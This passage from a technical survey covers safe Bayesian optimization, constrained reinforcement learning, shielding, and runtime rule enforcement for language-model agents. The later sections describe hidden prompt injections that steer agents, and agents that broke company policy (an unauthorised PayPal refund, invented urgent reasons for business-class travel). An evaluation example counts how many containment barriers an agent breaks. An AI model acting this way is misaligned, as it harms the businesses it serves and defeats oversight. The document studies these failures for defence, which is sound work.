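In the line example, the threshold is 0 and the assumed L is 2, but suppose the function can really change by up to 4 per unit of distance. The experimenter has worked outwards to x = 0.8 and gets a reading of 0.3. Readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, so the true value there is at least 0.2. Since 0.2/2 = 0.1, the algorithm certifies everything up to x = 0.9.

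At a slope of 4, the function can fall by 0.4 between 0.8 and 0.9. The value at 0.9 may therefore be as low as −0.1 if the reading was exact, or −0.2 if noise raised the reading by the full 0.1. With the correct L, the algorithm would have certified points only up to 0.85.

The experimenter gets no warning before the violation at 0.9, which is the first reading inconsistent with L = 2. Suppose the readings at 0 and 0.5 were 1.1 and 0.7. The steepest slope between neighbouring readings is then about 1.3, well below the assumed limit of 2. The earlier steps were also too long, since with L = 4 the seed's margin of 1.0 certifies points only up to 0.25 rather than 0.5. But nothing went wrong at 0.5, and that success might easily have strengthened the experimenter's trust in L = 2.

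### How often SafeOpt fails in practice

Fiedler and colleagues measured what happens when B, or the interval width that depends on it, is wrong. Every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of set the width by a rule of thumb, often two standard deviations.

The first experiment checked the intervals alone, without running SafeOpt. It used 100 random functions on a line, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10, and 10,000 simulated noisy data sets for each function. For each data set, a Gaussian process with the correct kernel gave intervals of two standard deviations. On average, the function fell outside its intervals at some point on the line in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions.

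An interval can be wrong without causing a violation, for instance where the function is far above the threshold, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function. They set the threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that only part of the line was safe. They calculated the Lipschitz constant L from the function's actual slopes, measured on a fine grid, and added 10%. L was therefore right in every run, and only the interval width varied.

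On one function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with the two-standard-deviation rule broke the safety limit. The researchers then replaced the rule with a proper calculation, in which the number of standard deviations is B plus a term for the noise, and set δ to 1%. When B was set to the true norm of 10, none of the 10,000 runs broke the limit. When B was set to 2.5, which is too low, 1,338 runs (about 13%) broke it, although the guaranteed maximum was 1%.

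These striking figures come from the worst of the 100 functions. The full results are less alarming on average:

| How the interval width was set | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
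| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |

(Final performance is how far the recommended point lies along the way from the safety threshold to the function's highest value.)

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below the promised 1%, but the guarantee still fails because it is supposed to hold for every function within the norm bound, not just on average. An experimenter faces a single unknown function and cannot tell beforehand whether it is one with a low violation rate.

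Fiedler and colleagues observe that their method of generating test functions produces bumpier ones than a common alternative, and that bumpy functions are harder for the intervals to contain. Engineers who have used the two-standard-deviation rule without an accident may well have had less bumpy functions. However, the test favored SafeOpt in other ways, because both the kernel and L were correct. When they ran SafeOpt with a kernel that assumed the function varied four times more slowly than it did, violations returned even though they had supplied the norm used to generate the function.

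### Why a very cautious bound is no cure

Choosing a very high B to avoid the danger of a low one can prevent exploration from starting at all. In the table, 30% of runs never started exploring even with the correct norm, and doubling the bound raised this to 68%.

For example, suppose the Gaussian process starts with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.01. After one measurement, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1 at the measured point. The two-standard-deviation rule then puts the lower bound 0.2 below the best guess, while the proper bound is at least 1 below it with B = 10 and at least 2 below it with B = 20. After that one measurement, a seed whose true margin is 0.8 could certify its neighbours under the two-standard-deviation rule but not under either proper bound. Repeating the measurement helps only slowly, because halving the standard deviation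 takes about four measurements in total.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe queries when the guessed norm was 1, and when the guess was 25 it stayed safe but did not find the best point in the time available.

Fiedler and colleagues also point out that nobody has much intuition for what counts as a cautious norm. A civil engineer who is unsure of a load can double it and know roughly what the doubling allows for, but an experimenter who doubles a guessed norm of 5 has no way of knowing whether the true norm is 7 or 70.

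### LoSBO: safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues concluded that safety should not depend on the norm at all. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps most of SafeOpt but changes the rule for enlarging the safe set. The experimenter supplies L and a limit E on the size of the noise, so that no reading differs from the true value by more than E. After a query at x gives a reading y, a new point x′ joins the safe set if

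y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is the calculation in the line example above, where the reading was 0.3 and the noise allowance was 0.1. It does not use the Gaussian process.

The safety proof is the same as SafeOpt's, with y − E in place of the lower bound l(x). The reading y is at most E above the true value f(x), so f(x) ≥ y − E. Therefore f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for every point x′ that the rule admits.

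If L and E are correct, LoSBO never makes an unsafe query, however long it runs, so the guarantee has no failure probability δ. The kernel can be wrong, and the experimenter can change the width of the Gaussian process's intervals during a run, because the kernel and intervals now affect only which safe point to query next. The same proof works if the noise limit varies from point to point, or if the constant slope is replaced by another known limit on how much the function can fall over any given distance.

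In the experiments, LoSBO broke no safety limits, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. It reached 90.9% on the performance measure, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. The improvement came from using ordinary two-standard-deviation intervals, which make the search bolder. These intervals are too narrow to be trusted for safety, but they can't cause a violation in LoSBO because it uses them only to choose among safe points.

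LoSBO has several costs:

- **It loses SafeOpt's exploration guarantee.** SafeOpt's proof that it will eventually cover the reachable set relies on the Gaussian process and the safe-set rule working together. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are awkward functions on which LoSBO would fail to explore properly, although they did not come across one.
- **It needs a strict limit on the noise.** Normally distributed noise has no such limit, since a very large error is always possible, if unlikely.
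- **It makes less use of repeated measurements.** SafeOpt can average ten readings at one point and narrow its interval there. LoSBO applies the full allowance E to every reading, although one luckily high reading among the ten can certify more than the others.
- **It may raise false alarms.** A truly safe point near the threshold can give a reading below h because of noise, and an operator might then order an emergency stop. Setting E to twice the actual noise limit prevents this, at the price of smaller steps. Fiedler and colleagues did this in their experiments.

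The experiments also don't show what happens when L is wrong, which is the most important question. Both LoSBO and SafeOpt received an L calculated from the true function, so the comparison only shows what happens when the norm is wrong. In the line example, where L is wrong, LoSBO would query x = 0.9 just as SafeOpt would.

### Attempts to estimate the norm or do without it

Other researchers have tried to repair the norm assumption, but *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still describes finding a reliable upper bound on the norm that is not too cautious as an open problem. Two papers that improve the intervals for difficult kinds of noise, *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), assume a norm bound.

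Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues went furthest in estimating the norm during safe exploration. At each step their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, allowing for noise, then calculates their norms and chooses a bound near the highest. The bound starts high because the functions differ widely when there are few measurements, and it falls as more data make them alike. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the points already queried, so that a steep drop in a distant unsafe region doesn't hold up exploration near those points.

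In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. The algorithm then tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep balanced upright, in 30 iterations without an unsafe query. But the formal guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With the paper's settings, a run is guaranteed to be safe with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and that guarantee holds only with 99% confidence.

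The guarantee also requires the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions to be independent draws from one distribution. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. The true function is fixed, and nobody can sample from whatever process produced it. In the test on 200 functions, both the true functions and the random ones were sums of kernel bumps, so the assumption was close to correct. For a new physical system, the assumption is a guess about what sort of function the system is likely to have. This guess is more flexible than a single number and responds to data, but the data can't confirm it.

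A later method, from *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), needs neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. The experimenter describes a random process that could have produced the unknown function, draws many functions from it that fit the data, and uses their highest and lowest values at each point as the interval. The process may include sudden jumps, which neither SafeOpt nor LoSBO can handle. This method also tuned a Furuta pendulum in 20 iterations without a violation. With the paper's settings, however, the theorem allows up to a 10% chance of a violation at each query, or up to two violations on average over 20 queries. The paper leaves to future work what happens if the experimenter describes the wrong process.

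Wenzel and colleagues have a more precise method for a different situation. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, track how the norm of the simplest fitting curve rises, and extrapolate to where it will level off. For the sine wave under the middle kernel, whose true norm is 21.19, their upper estimate was 21.29. But the method needs many noise-free measurements, up to 513 in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and all of them must be safe to take. It suits engineers who want a fast approximation to a controller they can already compute offline, because they can run that computation as often as they like, but it doesn't help when a single careless measurement could wreck the equipment.

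The remaining line of work deals with noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* allows noise that is larger at some points than others, or that occasionally produces extreme errors. The algorithm simulates many noise values and takes the largest as its limit. In one test where the noise had both features, a standard safe optimizer made an unsafe query and the new algorithm did not. However, the experimenter must be able to simulate the noise and still know the norm. The researchers set the norm to 1 throughout, including when they tuned a simulated robot arm.

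### Which assumptions an engineer can check

All of these methods still require outside knowledge, but they require different kinds, some of which are much easier to get than others.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that control engineers can get a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, whereas they cannot at present get a norm bound from established engineering knowledge.

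For example, suppose a 2-kilowatt heater warms a well-stirred tank holding 10 kilograms of water. Each query heats the tank from the same starting temperature for a chosen number of seconds, and the water must not exceed 60 °C. Warming the water by one degree takes about 41,900 joules, and the heater supplies 2,000 joules per second. The temperature therefore cannot rise faster than 0.048 °C per second, even with perfect insulation, and this limit is L. The thermometer's specification might give a maximum error of 0.5 °C, which is E. If a five-minute run ends with a reading of 58 °C, the proven margin is 1.5 °C, and LoSBO certifies any run up to 31 seconds longer. An engineer can check every number before the experiment, and conservation of energy guarantees L.

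Slopes are harder to bound in feedback systems. The example that is stable at a = 0.9999 and unstable at a = 1.0001 obeys a simple law, yet its slope near a = 1 is enormous and grows with the length of the run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cautions that an upper bound on L "is not trivial" to find in practice. A simulation can help, because engineers can crash a simulated machine as often as they like and measure its slopes everywhere, including in the unsafe region. They then have to assume that the real machine's slopes are no steeper than the simulated one's, but they can at least discuss that assumption in familiar terms.

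The noise limit is similar. Repeated readings at a safe point show how large the errors usually are, but the largest possible error has to be worked out from the sensor's design.

The Gaussian process prior can also be learned from earlier experiments on similar systems, such as tuning sessions on the same kind of robot under different conditions. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) looks for the prior with the narrowest intervals that still cover the earlier data reliably. On test functions and a high-precision motion system, safe optimizers using these learned priors needed fewer queries and remained safe. The method assumes that the earlier functions are representative of the new one, for example because the same random process generated them all. That assumption is reasonable for a robot from an established production line, but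 much less so for the first robot of a new design.

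## Safety over sequences of actions: constrained decision processes, safe return and shielding

SafeOpt can follow any certified query with any other, because it assumes that a query leaves the system unchanged. After testing one drone setting, for example, it can test a very different one next. But a rover crossing unknown ground can move only to places next to its current position, and each move changes which moves are possible afterwards.

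A step can therefore be harmless and still lead to a situation where every later step does harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. In a safety test based only on the car's present position, every position would pass until it was too late to stop.

Researchers have tried limiting total harm, requiring a safe way to return, and using a model of the environment to filter actions. These approaches need different prior knowledge and give quite different guarantees.

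### A rover on six squares

The usual description of such problems is a *Markov decision process*. Picture a rover on a grid of six squares, each 1 metre wide, with these heights in metres:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | A: 10.0 | B: 10.0 | C: 10.2 |
| Bottom row | D: 9.9 | E: 9.0 | F: 10.1 |

The rover can drive down any of these slopes, but it can climb at most 0.4 metres in one move. Attempting a steeper climb damages its motors. The Markov decision process has five parts:

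- **States.** These are the six squares.
- **Actions.** The rover can move up, down, left or right, as long as it stays on the grid.
- **Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a).** These give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Moving right from A leads to B with probability 1.
- **Rewards.** The rover earns 10 points for arriving at F, where there is an interesting rock, and nothing for any other move.
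- **A starting state.** The rover starts at A.

"Markov" means the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the rover got there.

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where t counts the moves from 0, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the route A–B–C–F earns 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A rover that visits D first and then comes back needs five moves and earns 6.6. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner has to find a good policy by trial and error.

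Driving down from B into square E does no damage, but every move out of E does damage because the climbs are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. An algorithm that evaluated each move separately, as SafeOpt evaluates queries, could certify the move into E as safe.

### A budget for expected harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost C for each move and a limit d on the expected total cost. The problem becomes

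maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] is the expected total cost, calculated in the same way as the reward. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. If the states are few and the transition probabilities known, a standard technique called linear programming finds the best policy.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still risk a disaster. Suppose d = 1 and there is no discounting. A careful policy scrapes the rover a little on every run, at a cost of 1. A reckless policy takes a shortcut along the rim of a crater. On each run there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rover falls in and is lost, at a cost of 1,000; otherwise the cost is zero. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the limit. If the reckless policy earns even slightly more reward, it is the correct solution to the problem as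 stated. An operator who uses it for 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of losing at least one rover.

The designer can partly fix this by setting the cost of a disaster to 1 and of everything else to 0. The expected cost is then the probability of a disaster, and d = 0.001 limits that probability to 0.1%. Discounting weakens the limit, though. With γ = 0.99, a disaster at step 200 counts as only 0.13, so a policy with a 0.7% chance of a disaster at that step would still meet the limit. A limit of zero would rule out any chance of disaster, but a learner that discovers costs by incurring them cannot respect such a limit from the start.

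### Does the limit hold during training?

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues set out to keep the cost near its limit throughout training, and not merely at the end. Their method, CPO, trains a neural network to act as the policy. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy acts for a while, and the algorithm records the rewards and costs.
2. From these records, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would alter the expected reward and the expected cost.
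3. It chooses the change with the highest estimated reward, provided that the estimated cost stays within d and the new policy stays within a distance δ of the old one. (The distance is the average *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)
4. If the records suggest that the new policy would still break the limit, the algorithm takes a smaller step in the same direction.

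Step 3 limits the distance because the records cover only the states that the old policy visited. They provide little evidence about a new policy that visits other states.

Even with perfect estimates, the new policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε measures how much a single action from the new policy can change the expected total cost, in the state where that change is largest. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the allowed excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing. A stricter version of the update keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is, but its steps are too small to be practical.

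In simulation, the practical method did much better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues trained a moving point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. The point and the ant also learned to gather apples while avoiding bombs. In every task, CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit and mostly kept it there.

A comparison method penalizes unsafe behaviour, raising the penalty weight when that behaviour exceeds the limit and lowering it when it falls below. The method is guaranteed to meet the limit only once training has settled. In the ant's circle task, it roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th round, when the ant learned to run and violations increased faster than the penalty weight could rise. Fixed weights did no better. With a weight of 1, the ant earned its reward but with an enormous amount of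 unsafe behaviour, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

CPO's limit therefore holds only approximately during training, and only on average over runs. In these experiments, the agent incurred a cost of 1 for each time step it spent in an unsafe state, and the limit allowed some time there. That suits a robot that can survive a few bumps. Achiam and colleagues also expect an occasional bad update to push the policy over the limit. When the ordinary update cannot bring it back, CPO makes an update that ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. This recovery step depends on the agent surviving whatever happened in the meantime.

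### Certifying a way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to moving agents. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, each state s has an unknown safety value f(s), which the agent can measure only by going there. SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where every action leads, and it also needs SafeOpt's assumptions about smoothness.

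SafeMDP certifies a new state only if the state passes three tests:

- **It is safe.** The state passes SafeOpt's safe-set rule, applied from a state that is already certified.
- **The agent can reach it.** One action leads there from a state that the agent can already visit.
- **The agent can return from it.** A path leads back to the states that the agent could already visit, and every state on the path passes the safety test.

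Kim and colleagues use the term *ergodicity* for being able to reach a state and return from it through safe states. The return route can differ from the outward one and can pass through states the agent has never visited, as long as the data are enough to certify those states as safe.

On the rover's grid, the danger depends on the move as well as the square, since driving down from F to E is harmless but climbing from E to F is not. Turchetta and colleagues therefore add an artificial state for each move, so that the move itself has a safety value. Starting from A, SafeMDP can certify B and D, then C, then F. It leaves out E, which passes the first two tests but has no safe exit. It can do this without identifying E as a hollow, because E stays uncertified unless the data are sufficient to establish that the climb out is gentle enough.

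The rest of the algorithm resembles SafeOpt, except that the agent must take the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander before it can take a measurement. The seed set must also be connected, meaning the agent can get from any seed state to any other without leaving the set. A single state with an action that leads back to itself meets this requirement.

The guarantee also resembles SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent passes through is safe. The agent also eventually explores everything it could certify, reach and return from, up to accuracy ε. The theorem bounds the number of measurements this takes but not the distance travelled, and the agent may have to cross the whole safe set between measurements.

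### A crater on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, at 1 metre resolution. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at a more cautious 25 degrees. The rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill too steep to climb in one corner and a crater it could enter but not leave in another. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted its first unsafe move.

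| Method | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater |
| Same, without the return test | Soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target |
| Same, without the safety test | Crossed the crater's edge and later tried an unsafe move |
| Same, without seeking out expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small area |
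| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison shows that checking whether each move is safe is not enough. The rover without the return test never attempted a steep climb, but its exploration still ended almost immediately.

The test was easier than a real mission in some ways. The researchers tuned the Gaussian process for both safety and useful exploration on this terrain. They also set the width of the confidence intervals by hand, as most users of SafeOpt do, because the theoretical width made the rover very cautious.

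### When moves have random results

SafeMDP assumes that every action leads exactly where the agent intends. Suppose the ground at B is loose, and a rover driving from B to C slides down into the hollow at E one time in ten. SafeMDP would still send the rover to C, because C is a safe square with an easy way back, without accounting for the slide.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such environments. It extends GoOSE, which had added goals to this kind of exploration, so that both the route out and the route back allow for random slips. The algorithm first lists the states that pass the safety test. It keeps a state only if some action there might bring the agent closer to the certified set and has no chance of taking it off the list. Removing one state can make others fail this check, so the algorithm repeats the check until it removes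 no more states. From any remaining state, the agent can return to the certified set with probability 1, although slips may make the journey long.

The algorithm then certifies a new state only if some move could reach it and every place where that move might end is on the list. On the loose ground at B, it would reject the move to C because E is not on the list. F is then excluded too, because the only other way there is through E. The rover can visit only A, B and D, so it never reaches the rock.

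Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials in eight simulated landscapes where the robot made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise drifted diagonally. The earlier method, which ignores this randomness, broke the safety limit in 65% of the trials and reached the goal in the remaining 35%. The new method reached the goal in every trial without breaking the limit. This is strong evidence of an improvement, although a method with a true failure rate of 3% could also have completed 80 trials without a failure.

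For robots that can stop anywhere rather than only at grid points, keeping track of the sets takes too much computation, so the researchers dropped the return test. The robot still checks that the places where it might land are safe, but it can get stuck. Over 425 runs, the share with violations fell from 49.8% with the older method to 6.8%, and the share that reached the goal rose from 41.8% to 70.4%. With a less cautious setting, which lowers the required confidence whenever the robot runs out of options, 88.5% of runs reached the goal and 9.9% had violations. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

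They also used the method to guide a simulated robot arm past containers of unknown weight without tipping them over. The older method tipped a container too far in 51% of 55 runs. The new one did so in 3.6% of runs or in none, depending on the amount of randomness assumed. In a smaller test on a real table, the arm reached its goal in both arrangements of Pringles cans, which were partly filled with rocks and packing foam, without knocking any over.

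In both the grid and continuous versions, the algorithm needs the transition probabilities in advance. It learns which places are dangerous but not how the ground makes the rover slide. The section on irreversible failure covers learners that have to discover the traps on their own.

### Shielding

A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces any action that could break a formally stated rule. It checks only the learner's actions, so the learner can be a neural network that nobody understands. Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in four steps, which they illustrate with a learner that opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank to save energy.

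**1. State the rule.** The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens, and closed for at least three seconds each time it closes. The researchers write this in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("in the next second") to ordinary logic:

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), and the same with open and close exchanged

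The third formula means that if the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. Shields of this kind enforce rules that something bad never happens, and any violation of such a rule shows up after a finite number of steps.

**2. Model the environment.** The model can be crude, but it has to include everything the tank might do. Here it contains only the possible flows. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. The model needs no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater's energy use, which the learner has to find out.

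**3. The algorithm finds the states from which the rule can always be kept.** It treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. It removes the states that already break the rule, then repeatedly removes any state where every action could lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the *winning region*.

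**4. Filter the actions.** The shield allows an action only if every result the model permits is in the winning region. It can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it isn't allowed.

In the worst case an open valve raises the level by 2 litres per second. Working backwards in whole litres gives the upper edge of the winning region:

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest level from which the tank cannot be forced to overflow |
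| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 |
| 3 (about to open) | 93 |

The shield therefore keeps the valve closed if the learner tries to open it above 93 litres. A simpler monitor that checked only the current level would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, and the tank could be full three seconds later. Closing the valve commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, during which it could lose 3 litres, so the shield also forbids closing it below 4 litres.

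Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never breaks the rule or runs out of allowed actions, whatever the learner does. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when that action could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment that fits the model.

The shielded learners broke no rules in simulations of the tank, robots on grids, a car driving round a block and a submarine game. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. In most of the tests, the shield also made learning faster. But the shield has to stay on after training, because a learner that is never exposed to the results of its unsafe choices may never stop making them.

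### A missing transition

The proof covers only environments that fit the model. Suppose the pressure in the pipe sometimes surges, so that 3 litres can flow in per second. The model has no transition in which the level rises by 3. At 93 litres the shield allows the valve to open, because in the model the level can reach at most 99 litres after three seconds. With surges it can reach 102, and the tank then overflows even though the shield applied its rule correctly at every step.

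The shield behaves even worse after the first surge. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to succeed in environments that fit the model. From then on, every action counts as acceptable, so the shield blocks nothing. An engineer could add an alarm or an emergency stop at that point, but it would come too late for the tank because the three-second rule prevents the valve from closing early.

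The obvious precaution is to make the model broader. If it allowed inflows of up to 3 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 90 litres, which would protect the tank from surges of that size but leave the learner a little less freedom. However, the designer has to anticipate the surge. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for some model the main downside of their approach, and argue that a model is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

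### Runtime rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act through *tool calls*, structured requests to other software such as "look up this order" or "send this email". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction hidden in an email or web page can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of individually ordinary calls. Most defences that come with these agents check each call or prompt separately.

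Researchers have recently begun to enforce rules about whole sequences of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system in which developers write rules such as "before showing an order's details, the agent must have identified the user, and that user must own the order". When the model proposes a tool call, a logic solver checks whether the sequence so far, with the new call added, could still satisfy all the rules. If it couldn't, Agent-C blocks the call and makes the model generate a different one.

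The researchers tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The figures show how far the agents' tool calls conformed to the company's rules:

| Agent | No safeguard | With Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% |
| Open-weight models, average | 37.8% | 100% |

On the open-weight models, a system that uses a second language model as a judge reached 73.8%, and AgentSpec, an earlier system of hand-written rules, reached 82.3%. With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of its tasks within the rules, up from 71.8%, and GPT-5 completed 70.6%, up from 66.1%. Without a safeguard, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account because the customer insisted, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

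The perfect scores are less surprising given that Agent-C allows a call only after the solver has approved it. Kamath and colleagues prove that this keeps every finished sequence within the formal rules. The proof assumes that no other process changes the data the tools use. If someone reassigned an order between the check and the call, the agent could break the rule, just as the pressure surge floods the tank.

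*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original idea of a shield. It starts with a company's written manual. In its example, an employee booking a business trip must check the distance first, may not fly distances under 500 kilometres, and may travel in business class only if there is an urgent reason and economy is full. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

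MENTOR uses language models to translate the manual into temporal logic once, in advance. Software then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, much like the one for the tank, and works out which calls would make it impossible to finish the task within the rules. MENTOR blocks those calls and suggests a useful next step, because agents that only get refusals tend to repeat the same blocked call.

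Each task was run five times and counted as a success only if all five runs passed. On four sets of tasks, MENTOR improved the results of both commercial models tested, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their largest gain was from 34% to 61%, for GPT-5.4 mini on airline bookings. The smallest, from 23% to 26% for Haiku on retail tasks, is well within the margin of error. Llama 3.1, a weak open model, went from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks.

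These results fall well short of 100%, partly because the measure is strict and a run can fail without a forbidden call, for example if the agent never finishes. MENTOR's guarantee is also weaker than the tank's. Nobody has proved that the translated rules match the manual. A language model also has to turn the task and some of the tools' replies into labels for the shield, and a wrong label puts the shield in the wrong state. Anand and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that the shield controls only tool calls, not what the agent writes to people.

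Agent-C and MENTOR work well where a company has a short list of tools and knows roughly what each one does. A tool that runs arbitrary programs is much harder to model, because a single permitted call can have almost any effect. An agent could then follow every rule about the order of its calls and still do something its designers never modeled.

### The three approaches compared

CPO stands for constrained Markov decision processes in this table, since a guarantee during training depends on the learning method.

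| | Needs to know in advance | Guarantees | Can violations occur while it learns? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained Markov decision process, with CPO | A cost for every step, a limit d and a starting policy within the limit | Expected cost stays near d after each update, by a bound that can be very loose; no promise about any single run | Yes. The budget allows them, and an update can overshoot it |
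| SafeMDP | Where every action leads, a connected seed set, the safety threshold, the Lipschitz constant and a bound on the RKHS norm | With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent visits only safe states, keeps a safe way back and eventually explores all it can certify | With probability at most δ if the assumptions hold; otherwise there is no guarantee |
| Shielding | A formal rule, a model of everything the environment might do and a reliable reading of the current state | The agent never breaks the rule, whatever the learner tries | No, if the model is complete; a single missing transition removes the guarantee |

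## What a query, a safety function and a safe set would be in an AI evaluation

Every method so far starts with a list of possible queries, a quantity to measure and a limit. AI evaluations don't come with these, so an evaluator who wanted to use SafeOpt would have to choose all three.

The query is the easiest of the three to define. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) treats the thing under test as a configuration of a language model, a sampling method, a prompt, the agent's tools and environment, and a function that decides which runs count as unsafe. A query can therefore be a pair x = (m, c), where m is the model and c is the conditions of the run. Adding a tool or rewriting the prompt makes a new query.

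The same paper scores a configuration by the probability that a run is safe, ignoring runs that are too improbable to count. This probability could serve as the safety function f(x), but a single run shows only whether harm occurred, which is too little information for SafeOpt. A graded measure would suit it better. For example, if an agent would have to break through four barriers in sequence to affect anything outside the test, the number of barriers still intact at the end of a run can serve as the safety function.

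| Term | In an AI evaluation | In the four-barrier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query x | One test run of a stated model under stated conditions | An eight-hour run of one agent |
| Safety function f(x) | How far the run stays from doing harm outside the test | Barriers intact at the end |
| Safety threshold h | The lowest acceptable value | 1 |
| Violation | A run that falls below the threshold | The agent breaks all four barriers |
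| Seed set | Runs that the evaluators accept as safe in advance | A one-hour run |
| Safe set | Runs certified so far, from the data and the assumptions | After the one-hour run, every run of up to eight hours |

### Changing the conditions or changing the model

Evaluators can explore by keeping one model and varying the conditions, for example by allowing longer runs, more agents or more network access, or by putting more effort into elicitation. They can also keep the conditions fixed and test a series of increasingly capable models. SafeOpt's rule needs a distance between queries in either case, but the distance between two sets of conditions has little in common with the distance between two models.

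For conditions, some distances are natural. Evaluators can measure run length in doublings. In the four-barrier example, suppose they assume that each doubling costs at most one barrier, so L = 1, and that runs of the same length always end the same way. The search might then go as follows:

| Run length | Barriers intact | Further doublings certified | Safe set now reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
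| 1 hour | 4 | 3 | 8 hours |
| 8 hours | 3 | 2 | 32 hours |
| 32 hours | 2 | 1 | 64 hours |
| 64 hours | 1 | 0 | 64 hours |

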